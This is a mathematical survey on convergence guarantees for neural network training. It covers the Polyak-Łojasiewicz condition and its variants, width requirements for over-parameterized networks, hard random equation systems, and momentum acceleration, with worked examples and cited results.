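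On a finite training set, the student network's output is linear in the parameters until some neuron switches on or off for a training input, because the outgoing weights are fixed. If no input lies exactly on a kink, the loss near a solution is a convex quadratic, and both local convexity and the PL condition hold. But the region where this is true can be tiny. In the two-neuron example with N training inputs, the wedge is typically empty only when ε falls below about 0.8/N, which is 0.00008 for 10,000 inputs. At larger distances, the population loss is the better guide.

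Very wide networks avoid the problem in another way. *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture* (2022) uses their near-linearity to extend PL* from the random starting point to a ball around it. Gradient descent then finds a solution before the neurons have moved far enough to align with one another. Safran and colleagues object that this explanation does not cover their setting. Earlier work by two of them shows that such kernel arguments cannot explain how a network learns even one ReLU neuron unless the network's width is exponential in d.

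### A cross-shaped solution set and the Łojasiewicz exponent

The PL condition also fails at the origin of the product model with target 0, where the two lines of solutions cross and K = w₁² + w₂² vanishes. Convergence towards that point is slow. With L = ½(w₁w₂)², gradient flow on the diagonal w₁ = w₂ = a follows da/dt = −a³. Starting from a = 1, the loss is

L(t) = 1/(2(1 + 2t)²).

It falls by a factor of 100 by t = 4.5, but the next factor of 100 takes until t = 49.5.

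The flow converges faster from other starting points. It keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so from (1, 0.9) it converges to a point on the axis where K = 0.19, and convergence is eventually linear. Changing the target slightly also restores the PL condition, as Cooper's theorem would suggest, but the constant can be small. For a target of 0.01, the flow along the diagonal converges to (0.1, 0.1), where K is only 0.02, so solutions near a degenerate one can also be slow to reach.

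A more general inequality covers all these cases:

‖∇L‖ ≥ C(L − L*)^α.

The power α is the Łojasiewicz exponent, and the PL condition is the case α = ½. If L* = 0, the loss decreases along gradient flow at the rate ‖∇L‖², which is at least C²L^(2α). For α > ½, integrating this bound shows that the loss is at most of order t^(−1/(2α − 1)).

| Exponent α | Example | Loss after time t |
|---|---|---|
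| ½ | Product model near a solution, target 1 | Exponential decay |
| ⅔ | Two ReLU neurons imitating one | Order 1/t³ |
| ¾ | Product model at the origin, target 0 | Order 1/t² |
| 1 | e⁻ʷ as w grows | Order 1/t |

The exponent also controls how far the parameters travel. The path has length at most L(w₀)^(1−α)/(C(1 − α)), which is finite for every α < 1, so a flow that stays where the inequality holds still converges to a solution, even if slowly. The bound is no longer finite at α = 1.

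The ⅔ in the table follows from the two-neuron calculation, where the gradient is of order ε² and the loss of order ε³. Under gradient flow, ε then decays like π/(2t) and the loss like 1.6/t³. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, proved that this rate is typical when a student network with two or more neurons learns a single teacher neuron from small random weights. The student's neurons first turn towards the teacher, then grow until their combined length nearly matches the teacher's. In the last phase, the differences between their components perpendicular to the teacher shrink no faster than 1/t. The loss is at least a constant times the cube of those differences, which gives a lower bound of order 1/t³ for gradient flow. Gradient descent has a matching upper bound. A student with only one neuron converges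 linearly.

The 1/t³ rate is slow only compared with a good linear rate. In the two-neuron example, the loss reaches one millionth at about t = 120, while a linear rate with a very small μ could take much longer. The slowdown matters most when training has to reach a very low loss.

*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) proves the inequality with α = 1 for teachers with several neurons. The paper replaces ReLU with the absolute value and sets each outgoing weight equal to the length of the neuron's weight vector, which makes the loss smooth. Once the loss is below a threshold that depends only on the teacher, gradient descent brings it below any ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, at a rate that does not depend on the number of student neurons. Reaching the threshold is harder, and the paper's guarantee for a simple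 random initialization needs a number of neurons exponential in d.

### A minimum at infinity

Cross-entropy creates a different problem when a classifier can separate the training data perfectly. With one parameter and one positive example, the loss is L(w) = log(1 + e⁻ʷ), which has no minimizer. Its slope is about −L when L is small, so PL* fails for every positive μ.

Gradient flow from w = 0 takes until about t = 100 to reduce the loss to 0.01, and until about t = 10,000 to reduce it to 0.0001. The parameter grows only like log t. This loss is convex but doesn't satisfy the gradient inequality. Sontag uses the simpler function e⁻ʷ to show that an inequality with α = 1 doesn't even guarantee that a minimizer exists.

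The failure matters less if the aim is only to classify the data correctly. Here, correct classification requires only a loss below log 2, about 0.69, and PL* holds with a positive constant on any bounded range of w. Softening the label also removes the problem. With a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1, the minimizer is finite, at w ≈ 2.2, and the loss is strongly convex around it.

### Conditions that could replace PL*

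One alternative to PL* is to require that the gradient point roughly towards the solutions, without requiring it to be large. *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023) develops this idea for stochastic gradient descent. If w̄ is the solution nearest to w, the aiming condition requires

⟨∇L(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ θL(w) for some θ > 0.

The gradient inequality holds in both degenerate examples. For L = ½(w₁w₂)², the nearest solution to a point with |w₁| ≥ |w₂| is (w₁, 0), and the inner product is exactly 2L. When the two student neurons move apart, the inner product is about 3L. The gradient is weak in these cases, but a small enough gradient descent step still moves the weights closer to the solution.

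Its purpose is to improve on the slow rate that the PL theory guarantees for stochastic gradient descent. Let L be the average of nonnegative, β-smooth losses on individual examples. For a step of size η, expanding the square as in the convex case shows that the expected squared distance to the solution set falls by at least

2ηθL − 2βη²L.

The second term comes from the noise. With η = θ/(2β), it cancels half of the progress. This step size does not depend on the number of examples. If the loss also grows quadratically with distance, as the PL condition implies, the expected squared distance shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − θ²μ/(4β) per step.

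Without quadratic growth, the same calculation bounds the average expected loss over N steps by dist(w₀)²/(ηθN), where dist(w₀) is the initial distance to the solution set. This 1/N rate is familiar from convex optimization and also applies near degenerate solutions, as long as the iterates stay where the aiming and smoothness conditions hold. The aiming condition also explains the exponents, because dividing it by the distance gives ‖∇L‖ ≥ θL/‖w − w̄‖, which is an inequality with α = 1 wherever the distance is bounded. Zhou and colleagues used a similar argument, and Xu and Du improved the exponent to α = ⅔ by choosing a global minimum close to the current weights.

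The aiming condition still excludes stationary points with positive loss, such as the origin in the product model with target 1. It is also undefined for separable cross-entropy, where no nearest solution exists.

*Loss Landscape Characterization of Neural Networks without Over-Parametrization* (2024) proposes a related condition for models that may not fit every example. It applies to each example's loss ℓᵢ separately. With constants a > b > 0, it requires

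⟨∇ℓᵢ(w), w − w̄⟩ ≥ a(ℓᵢ(w) − ℓᵢ(w̄)) − b(ℓᵢ(w) − ℓᵢ*),

where w̄ is the nearest minimizer of the total loss and ℓᵢ* is the lowest value of ℓᵢ alone. If w̄ fits every example exactly, the right side reduces to (a − b)ℓᵢ(w), and the condition becomes aiming for each example. If some error is unavoidable, the last term adds slack, which can make room for saddle points.

Some examples, including two-layer ReLU networks, provably satisfy this condition. The other evidence comes from measurements along the training paths of larger models, including an LSTM (a recurrent network), transformers for language modelling and models from the AlgoPerf benchmark for training algorithms. The paper acknowledges that even many random seeds cannot reveal the whole landscape and that its theoretical values for the constants are not precise. A condition that holds along successful runs may still fail where other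 runs get stuck.

Most recent work modifies the gradient inequality instead of abandoning it. Karimi and colleagues trace a series of papers that relax the original requirements of interpolation, great width and square loss. Their most recent example for neural networks, from 2025, argues that deep networks converge quickly through regions where a local PL condition holds. Sontag (2026) discusses a version that lets the gradient level off at high loss:

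‖∇L‖² ≥ a(L − L*)/(b + L − L*).

Like Sontag's level-dependent condition, this version allows for the bounded gradients of logistic regression. But near a minimizer it reduces to the ordinary PL condition with exponent ½, so it does not cover redundant neurons or crossing solution sets.

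## How many parameters the guarantees require

The three views disagree partly because they describe models of different sizes. Liu and colleagues prove PL* for networks with far more parameters than constraints, while the student networks of Safran and colleagues have finitely many parameters and infinitely many constraints. Most networks in use lie between these extremes, where there is much less theory.

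### Very wide networks

A linear network with one input fixed at 1 shows how width helps. Give it h hidden units, with incoming weights a and outgoing weights b, and divide the output by √h:

f = (a₁b₁ + … + a_h b_h)/√h.

With this scaling, the output has typical size 1 when the weights start as independent standard Gaussians. For a single constraint, the tangent kernel K = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/h starts near 2 at any large width, because all 2h parameters contribute to it. But each aⱼ interacts only with its own bⱼ, so the eigenvalues of the output's Hessian are ±1/√h and shrink as the network gets wider.

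Moving the parameters a distance R changes the length of the weight vector by at most R. If K starts at 2, it therefore stays above (√2 − R/√h)² as long as R is below √(2h). For R = 5, this bound is 0.84 when h = 100 and 1.86 when h = 10,000. The wider network keeps almost the same kernel throughout the ball.

The general proof by Liu and colleagues has two steps. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of K at the starting point, and let H be the largest value of ‖Hᵢ‖, the norm of an output's Hessian, anywhere in a ball of radius R. Between the centre and any other point of the ball, each row of J changes by at most HR, so the whole matrix changes by at most √n·HR. Since K = JJᵀ and the norm of J is at most Lip(F),

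λ_min(K) ≥ λ₀ − 2·Lip(F)·√n·HR

throughout the ball. This step works for any smooth model and any starting point.

The second step is specific to wide networks. For D hidden layers of width h, Gaussian initial weights and a linear output layer, H is with high probability at most of order R^(3D)/√h, up to logarithmic factors. Substituting this into the first bound shows that PL* holds in the ball with a constant μ < λ₀ if the width is at least of order

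n·R^(6D+2)/(λ₀ − μ)².

Liu and colleagues extend the result to convolutional and residual networks.

The theorem also requires λ₀ to be positive. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* gives sufficient conditions for λ₀ to stay above a fixed positive number as the width grows: no two inputs are parallel, and the nonlinearity is analytic but not a polynomial, with bounded first and second derivatives. The network must also be wide enough for its random kernel to be close to the infinite-width limit, which adds a requirement of order n²/λ₀², with a factor that can grow exponentially with depth.

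With two hidden layers, the exponent of R is 14. Even if R and all the constants equal 1, the bound requires h ≥ n, so there are at least n² weights between the two hidden layers alone. For n = 10,000, that is 100 million parameters, or 10,000 per constraint. If R = 2, the required width rises to 164 million and the parameter count to about 27 quadrillion.

For gradient descent to reach a solution, the ball also has to contain the whole training path, so the convergence theorem sets R = 2·Lip(F)·‖r₀‖/μ, where r₀ is the initial residual. A smaller μ makes the inequality weaker at each point, but it then has to hold on a larger ball. When μ is well below λ₀, halving μ doubles R and multiplies the required width by 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

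μ can be any number below λ₀, and the value that minimizes the required width is ⅞λ₀ for two hidden layers. The required width is then proportional to 1/λ₀¹⁶, so halving λ₀ multiplies it by about 65,000. R also depends on n, because ‖r₀‖ normally grows like √n and Lip(F) can grow as fast. In the worst case, R is proportional to n, and the required width grows like n¹⁵.

Part of this steep growth comes from the method of proof. Gradient flow has the sharper path bound ‖r₀‖/√μ, and with it, halving μ multiplies the required width by only 2⁷ = 128. *Large-Time Analysis* bounds the change in J's smallest singular value instead of the change in K's smallest eigenvalue. For a fixed radius and small λ₀, this replaces the factor 1/λ₀² with 1/λ₀. Liu and colleagues call the near-constancy of the kernel a "powerful, if somewhat crude" tool. The bounds prove that sufficiently wide networks satisfy PL*,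 but they give little information about the smallest width that would work.

### The objection that features barely change

A network with an almost constant tangent kernel trains much like a linear model. In the linear network above, if the initial residual is 1, there is a solution about 0.7 away from the initial weights. With h = 10,000, reaching it takes a change of only about 0.005 in each of the 20,000 weights, whose typical size is 1. The hidden units compute nearly the same features after training as before. Researchers call this regime lazy training.

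Critics doubt that lazy training describes practical networks, which are useful largely because they learn features. Montanari and Subag (2023) write in *Solving systems of Random Equations via First and Second-Order Optimization Algorithms* that existing theory covers models with either far fewer parameters than constraints or far more, and that it makes "crude linearity approximations" in the second case. Safran and colleagues object that kernel arguments, which also concern the second case, cannot explain how a network learns even one ReLU neuron without exponential width.

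Liu and colleagues reply that linear convergence does not require a nearly constant kernel. PL* requires only a lower bound on λ_min(K), and K can change considerably while λ_min(K) stays above that bound. In the product model started at (1.5, 1), K fell by a quarter in three steps, and convergence was still fast.

They give two constructions in which the kernel can change substantially. The first adds a nonlinearity σ to the output layer of a wide network. The kernel entry for two examples is then multiplied by a factor σ′ for each example, and these factors can change during training. If |σ′| is always at least some ρ > 0, PL* still holds, with its constant multiplied by ρ².

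The other construction feeds the output of one model, f, into a second model, g. The kernel of the combined model is

K_g + J_g K_f J_gᵀ,

where J_g here contains the derivatives of g with respect to its inputs. Neither term has negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at least that of K_g. If g stays well-conditioned for every input that f may produce, then f is free to learn new features. An example is a network with a narrow "bottleneck" layer, where g is the part after the bottleneck.

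Both constructions still need one component with a well-conditioned kernel. For the nonlinear output layer, the proof takes this component from the lazy regime. The reply therefore shows that PL* is compatible with feature learning, but does not show that networks satisfy PL* while they learn features.

### Networks of ordinary width

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, avoid extreme width by assuming the properties that it would provide. They consider a region of radius R around the starting point and make three assumptions about the tangent kernel, which they divide by n along with the loss:

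- Its smallest eigenvalue at the start, λ₀, is positive.
- It changes by at most C per unit of distance within the region.
- The product CR is less than λ₀.

The smallest eigenvalue then stays above μ = λ₀ − CR throughout the region, so the PL condition holds there. If gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size never leaves the region, it converges linearly.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers provides the region for networks whose width is at least on the order of the depth cubed, regardless of n. It also proves that gradient descent stays inside the region, but only with a step size that shrinks over time. The new theorem uses a fixed step size and has to assume that the iterates stay inside. Aich and colleagues do not compute C or R for any network, so they do not show that any particular network meets the conditions.

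The assumptions also imply that the region contains an exact fit, although the theorem is stated as convergence to the lowest loss in the region. The bound on the kernel gives ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL, so a run that never leaves the region must drive the loss to zero.

In their main experiment, Aich and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. They used 11,982 images, a smooth nonlinearity, the square loss and 250 full-batch steps. They tracked the kernel's smallest eigenvalue on 100 of the images. They also measured the ratio of ½‖∇L‖² to L − L*, using the final loss in place of L*. The table gives the ratio's lowest value between steps 20 and 200.

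| Width | Step size | Parameters per example | λ_min at start (100 images) | Distance moved | Final loss | Lowest PL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 13 | 0.022 | 0.15 | 0.066 | 5.12 |
| 256 | 0.001 | 33 | 0.042 | 0.18 | 0.058 | 7.05 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 99 | 0.079 | 0.17 | 0.049 | 6.87 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 330 | 0.148 | 1.87 | 0.065 | 4.60 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 330 | 0.148 | 0.16 | 0.053 | 14.39 |

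At width 512, the eigenvalue fell by 22%, mostly in the first 15 steps, and then stayed level. Between steps 20 and 200, the gap to the final loss shrank by about 1.5% per step. The widest network moved more than ten times as far as the others at the same step size, and its eigenvalue fell by 83%. Halving the step size reduced that drop to 26%. Greater width therefore keeps training near its starting point only if the step size is small enough.

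However, the eigenvalue is too small to explain the speed of training. For the full dataset, the theorem divides JJᵀ by 11,982 instead of 100, and adding rows to J can never raise the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, so λ₀ at width 512 is at most 0.079 × 100/11,982, or about 0.0007. With a step size of 0.001, the theorem guarantees a reduction of less than 0.02% over 250 steps. The actual gradient was much larger than this worst case, probably because the residual pointed mainly in directions where the kernel's eigenvalues are large.

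The measured PL ratio also doesn't test the theorem directly. It takes a final loss of about 0.05 as the minimum, but the theorem's assumptions imply that the minimum is zero. Subtracting the final loss shrinks the denominator, which raises the ratio.

A further experiment trained a convolutional network with 736,293 parameters on 25,000 colour images in five classes, which makes 125,000 constraints. The PL ratio stayed above about 7 in the middle of all three runs, but the network was too large for the kernel to be tracked. Even this network, the closest of the experiments to p = n, had about six parameters per constraint.

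### Close to the threshold

As p approaches n from above, a generic tangent kernel becomes badly conditioned. When the entries of J are independent Gaussian numbers, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of K is, for large matrices, close to

((√p + √n)/(√p − √n))².

The table compares this standard random-matrix formula with the logarithmic bound that Liu and colleagues cite, converted into a ratio.

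| p/n | Ratio for large matrices | Ratio from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 180 |
| 2 | 34 | 590 |
| 1.1 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| 1.01 | 160,000 | 1.5 million |

For a linear model with such a Jacobian, the number of gradient descent steps is proportional to the ratio. Going from 1% more parameters than constraints to twice as many makes training thousands of times faster, while going from twice to ten times as many makes it only nine times faster.

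A neural network's kernel can also be well-conditioned at modest sizes, even though the entries of its Jacobian are not independent. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves this for a class of deep networks with random weights. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of weights between the last two hidden layers only needs to be proportional to n, so the whole network can have as few as about √n neurons. For n = 10,000, √n is 100, whereas the wide-network bound required at least 10,000 units in each layer.

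The first result guarantees that the smaller network has a good kernel at its random starting point, while the second guarantees that the much larger network keeps a good kernel throughout a ball that contains the training path. The proofs use most of the extra width to keep the kernel good across this ball.

### Systems that have solutions but resist algorithms

Good conditioning at the start is not always enough to reach a solution. Montanari and Subag study n random polynomial equations in p unknowns, where the vector of unknowns must have length 1. Each equation has independent Gaussian coefficients, and n and p grow together at a fixed ratio.

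Because the length is fixed, even linear equations need p to be larger than n. If the constant term and the linear part have equal variance, the unknowns can cancel the constants only when p is at least about 2n. More generally, a solution requires enough unknowns for the variable part of the equations to offset the constant part.

For nonlinear equations, there can be two separate thresholds. One is the number of unknowns at which solutions appear, and the other is the larger number at which an efficient algorithm can find them. Montanari and Subag compute both for two examples:

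- When each equation is a constant plus terms of degree 3, with variances 1 and 0.0625, both thresholds lie near n/p = 0.16, or about six unknowns per equation.
- When the variable terms have degree 10 and variance 0.11, solutions should exist up to n/p ≈ 0.41, but the best algorithm works only up to 0.35. Solutions therefore need about 2.4 unknowns per equation, and finding them takes about 2.9.

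The figures for the existence of solutions come from a non-rigorous method in statistical physics. For some other choices of the random equations, Montanari and Subag prove that such a gap exists. Within it, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − n − 1, so they are neither isolated nor, by a count of dimensions, rare.

The lower bound applies to Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes at most in proportion to a change in the coefficients. Montanari and Subag (2026) prove in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Solving Random Polynomial Equations* that no such algorithm can beat their earlier one, which uses gradients and Hessians. In the gap, Lipschitz algorithms do not come close to a solution. With high probability, their squared residual stays above a fixed fraction of its typical value at a point chosen independently of the equations.

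The proof runs the algorithm on many correlated copies of the equations, arranged in a tree so that copies on closer branches share more of their randomness. If the algorithm is Lipschitz, the angles between its outputs must follow the same tree almost exactly. Montanari and Subag show that no set of points with these angles can have an average error below the threshold.

These systems have well-conditioned tangent kernels at the start, because the Jacobian along the sphere is a Gaussian random matrix at any fixed point. In the degree-10 example with n/p = 0.38, between the two thresholds, the ratio of the kernel's largest to smallest eigenvalue is only about 18. If PL* held with a bounded condition number in a large enough region around the starting point, gradient descent would get close to a solution in a number of steps that doesn't grow with the system's size. The lower bound rules this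 out, because gradient descent run for a fixed number of steps is essentially a Lipschitz algorithm. The conditioning must therefore get worse somewhere between the starting point and the solutions.

Montanari and Subag also ran stochastic gradient descent on a related random system that is easier to simulate. Its final error was close to the predicted error of the best algorithm. With many unknowns per equation, two runs on the same equations with different random perturbations ended at nearly the same solution. With fewer unknowns per equation, but still well above the number at which training starts to fail, the two runs ended far apart. This change is gradual for stochastic gradient descent.

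The result concerns random equations, which lack the shared structure of a neural network's outputs. It is also unknown whether other polynomial-time algorithms can do better than Lipschitz ones. But the result shows that having more than twice as many parameters as constraints, a smooth solution set and a good kernel at the start does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a solution.

### When an exact fit does not exist

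Below the threshold, PL* fails at any minimum where the loss is positive, but training usually stops before it reaches one. Liu and colleagues therefore define a weaker condition, PL*_ε, which requires

½‖∇L(w)‖² ≥ μL(w)

only at points of a chosen region where L(w) ≥ ε. Below that level, the loss can have any shape.

Suppose a β-smooth loss satisfies PL*_ε in a ball of radius 2√(2βL(w₀))/μ around the starting point. Gradient descent with step size 1/β then stays in the ball and multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ/β per step until the loss falls below ε, which takes at most about (β/μ) log(L(w₀)/ε) steps. The proof is the same as for PL*, except that the inequality is needed only until the loss falls below ε. A similar theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, with a ball larger by a factor of about n/δ for failure probability δ.

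In the earlier example with the two equations w = 0 and w² = 1, the lowest loss is 0.375. For w ≥ 1, the loss is at least 0.5 and the inequality holds with μ = 1. Gradient descent with small steps therefore reduces the loss from 6.5 at w = 2 to 0.5 at a linear rate. The guarantee weakens closer to the minimum. At w = 0.8, the loss is 0.385 and the largest possible μ is 0.065.

The ordinary PL condition explains this trade-off. If it holds with constant α and lowest loss L*, then wherever L ≥ ε,

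½‖∇L‖² ≥ α(L − L*) ≥ α(1 − L*/ε)L.

A target of twice the lowest loss gives μ = α/2, while a target 1% above the lowest loss gives μ ≈ α/100. PL*_ε is useful when the target loss is well above the minimum. It does not require the ordinary PL condition to hold near the minimum, so it also allows the degenerate minima that redundant neurons create.

This is hard to prove for a real network. When p < n, the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero, so it cannot serve as μ. A proof would have to show that the residual stays away from the directions in which K vanishes for as long as the loss is above ε. Liu and colleagues leave the application to neural networks to future work.

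### Language models

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. A model normally can't fit such data exactly, partly because the same context can have different continuations. Suppose four documents begin with the same phrase, and one word follows it in three of them and another word in the fourth. The best possible prediction gives the two words probabilities of ¾ and ¼, so the average cross-entropy can't fall below 0.56, however many parameters the model has.

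Repeated contexts also rule out PL* for arbitrary targets at any width. Two identical inputs produce identical rows in J, so K is singular. The wide-network theorems avoid this case by assuming that no two inputs are parallel.

Long contexts rarely repeat exactly, so conflicting continuations mainly affect the openings of documents and text that recurs. For other text, the size of the training set matters. Morris and colleagues' example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Even if each token counts as only one constraint, the model is far below p = n. The square loss would count every possible next token as a separate output, which multiplies n by the size of the vocabulary.

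The theory of stochastic gradient descent under interpolation does not apply to pretraining. Individual tokens keep a positive loss and their gradients keep pointing in different directions, so the noise does not vanish and the step size has to shrink.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many large models are trained on about as many data points as they have parameters, or more. They conjecture that such models still behave as if they were over-parameterized early in training, and that for many of them the whole path up to the stopping point satisfies PL*_ε. This would explain fast progress without an exact fit, but it does not follow from the parameter count, and they offer no proof or measurement.

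In fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller specialized dataset, a model can have many more parameters than target tokens. For example, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each contain 500,000 target tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters has 16,000 for each. If no prompt has conflicting answers, the model may be able to give every target token a probability close to 1. Requiring exact values for all outputs would be stricter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would impose 50 billion constraints, more than the model has parameters.

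Even when fine-tuning can fit every answer, cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so PL*_ε suits this loss better than PL*. The wide-network theorems do not apply directly, because fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Only the first step of their proof carries over, and it requires a smooth model and a loss that satisfies the gradient inequality as a function of the model's outputs. Using that step would require knowing the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at the pretrained weights and how sharply the outputs curve around those weights.

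## Which guarantees of convex optimization carry over

Strong convexity guarantees that gradient descent converges at a linear rate and gets closer to the minimizer at every step. It also makes some momentum methods provably faster and ensures that the minimizer is unique. Not all of these guarantees hold when a loss satisfies the PL condition but isn't convex. In the table, κ is β/α under strong convexity and β/μ under the PL condition.

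| Guarantee | Strong convexity | PL condition without convexity |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary points are global minima | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient descent | Order κ log(1/ε) steps | Order κ log(1/ε) steps |
| Nesterov's method | Order √κ log(1/ε) steps | No gain in general, but a similar gain close to a smooth solution |
| Newton-type methods | Quadratic convergence near the minimum | Kept by cubic regularization, but plain Newton steps can jump far away |
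| Distance to the nearest solution | Shrinks at every gradient step | Can grow for a while |
| Solution reached | Always the same | Depends on the start and the method |
| Checking the condition | Bound the Hessian's eigenvalues | No simple general test |

### A linear rate without a fallback

Gradient descent still converges linearly under the PL condition. Karimi and colleagues cite an argument by Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani that the condition is also necessary for linear convergence.

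Bach's objection that μ may be too small to be useful also applies to strongly convex losses, since α can be just as small. But a convex loss has a second guarantee, the 1/N rate, which does not depend on α. Suppose κ is 100 million and the initial loss is as high as smoothness allows for its distance from the minimizer. The 1/N bound is then better than the linear bound for about the first 2 billion steps.

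Karimi and colleagues point out that for least squares, μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian and can be arbitrarily close to zero. Even then, the 1/N bound still applies because least squares is convex. A nonlinear model past the interpolation threshold has no such bound unless another property, such as the aiming condition, provides one.

A small μ also raises the level at which stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size η stalls. In the retrospective's bound, this level is ηβσ²/(2μ) above the minimum, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the gradient noise. If μ is ten times smaller, the gap above the minimum is ten times larger and the approach to that level is ten times slower.

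In practice, the worst-case μ matters less than the gradients along the training path. In experiments by Aich and colleagues, the bound based on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue guaranteed almost no progress in 250 steps, but the loss fell steadily.

### What Nesterov's method gains

Nesterov's method first extrapolates from the last two iterates and then takes a gradient step from the extrapolated point:

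vₜ = wₜ + γ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)
wₜ₊₁ = vₜ − η∇L(vₜ)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of momentum. In a long, narrow valley, steps along the valley point the same way and add up, while steps across it alternate in direction and partly cancel.

Under strong convexity, Nesterov acceleration converges much faster than gradient descent. According to *The exact worst-case asymptotic rate of Nesterov acceleration for strongly convex optimization* (2026), when the condition number κ is large, each accelerated step eventually multiplies the distance to the minimizer by about 1 − 2/(3√κ) in the worst case. For κ = 10,000, reducing the distance a thousandfold at this rate takes about 1,000 steps, compared with about 35,000 for gradient descent with the best fixed step size.

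Some momentum methods lack this guarantee even in the convex case. Polyak's older heavy-ball method, which evaluates the gradient at wₜ instead of vₜ, accelerates on convex quadratics but can cycle without converging on other strongly convex functions. *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (2026) credits Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut with proving that it does not accelerate in general in two or more dimensions. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to functions of one variable. With the best constant step size and momentum, the worst-case convergence factor per step in two or more dimensions is about 1 − 8/κ, compared with 1 − 2/κ for gradient descent. Heavy-ball therefore needs about a quarter as many steps in the worst case, but the number still grows in proportion to κ.

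### Why the PL condition alone does not allow acceleration

In *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions*, Yue, Fang and Lin (2022) proved that no method based only on gradients can match Nesterov's speedup on all PL functions. For large κ, they construct a smooth PL function on which every such method needs at least order κ log(1/ε) gradients to reduce the loss to ε times its initial value. Gradient descent matches this bound up to a constant factor.

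Their function links many coordinates in a chain. Each coordinate also has its own term, which pulls it towards zero except in a narrow notch around its starting value. At the start, every coordinate is in its notch, and the links are balanced everywhere except at the first coordinate, so the gradient is zero in all the others. Each new gradient can move at most one more coordinate, and momentum doesn't help, because a coordinate that has never moved has no momentum. The length of the chain is proportional to κ log(1/ε), and the loss stays above the target until about half of the coordinates have moved.

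The difficulty arises only before the iterates get close to the minimizer. Near the minimizer, the notches have no effect, and the function is a quadratic with a condition number of at most 5. Yue and colleagues also lengthen the chain as ε shrinks, so their theorem does not limit the final convergence rate on any fixed function.

In *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, Hermant (2026) tested this function with 4,550 coordinates, μ = 0.0001 and β = 1,000, so κ was 10 million. Over 1,000 steps, a carefully tuned version of Nesterov's method only matched tuned gradient descent. Both were far faster than the worst-case rate because the PL ratio along their paths was thousands of times larger than μ.

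The theorem gives a weak bound at this size. It shows that a method needs at least half as many gradients as there are coordinates, here 2,275 gradients, which is less than √κ ≈ 3,200. Hermant puts the constant hidden in the lower bound at around a million. The result rules out a general acceleration theorem for PL functions but leaves open how much momentum helps at moderate condition numbers.

### Acceleration close to a solution

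If the hard part is far from the solution, acceleration might return nearby. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions*, prove that it does when the loss has continuous second derivatives and satisfies the PL condition around a minimum. Started close enough, Nesterov's method converges to some nearby solution, and with the best settings each step eventually multiplies the distance by about

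1 − 2/√(3κ + 1).

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian at the solution. For a random Jacobian with 10% more parameters than constraints, κ is about 1,800. At that value, a thousandfold reduction takes about 250 steps, compared with about 6,200 for gradient descent.

The first step is to prove that the method converges at some linear rate, even a slow one. The iterates then converge to a single point, which lets Feng and Yuan replace the loss with its quadratic approximation there. Perpendicular to the solution set, the method behaves as it would on a strongly convex quadratic. Along the solution set, the gradient of the approximation is zero, so any remaining velocity shrinks by the factor γ at each step. With the best settings, this is faster than the perpendicular convergence, so the flat directions don't slow the method down.

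The theorem gives no estimate of how close is close enough, and the best settings depend on μ, which is rarely known. It applies to ReLU networks only where no kink interferes.

### Acceleration when the gradient aims well

Hermant looks for a property that allows acceleration from any starting point. Moving up the hierarchy of conditions isn't enough, because the hard function of Yue and colleagues also satisfies quasar strong convexity. Hermant instead adds a condition on the angle of the gradient. For a loss with a single minimizer w*, it requires

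⟨∇L(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ a‖∇L(w)‖‖w − w*‖ for some a > 0,

so a is a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to w*. The aiming condition used for stochastic gradient descent compares the same inner product with the loss instead, which mixes the angle with the size of the gradient.

With this condition, a version of Nesterov's method with randomized settings has a better guarantee than gradient descent, with high probability, if

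a ≥ (β₀/μ₀)^(1/4) · √(μ/β).

The constants μ₀ and β₀ come from the tightest quadratic bounds on the loss, (μ₀/2)‖w − w*‖² from below and (β₀/2)‖w − w*‖² from above. If they equal μ and β, the threshold is κ^(−1/4). For κ = 10,000 that is 0.1, so the downhill direction may be up to 84° off. Flat plateaus can lower μ without changing μ₀, which lowers the threshold further.

This test is sufficient but far from necessary. A strongly convex quadratic with κ = 10,000 has a ≈ 0.02 and fails the test, even though Nesterov's method accelerates on it. Hermant explains that the theorem combines the worst angle with the weakest gradient, even when they occur at different points.

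Hermant also relaxes the condition so that it has to hold only on a weighted average along the path, which allows several minimizers and some steps in poor directions. On the loss ½(y − sin x)² + 0.0005x², started at (0, 3), the downhill direction at first points away from the minimizer. Momentum carries the iterates further away, and more momentum worsens this. Gradient descent has a lower loss for up to 1,000 steps before the momentum method matches it.

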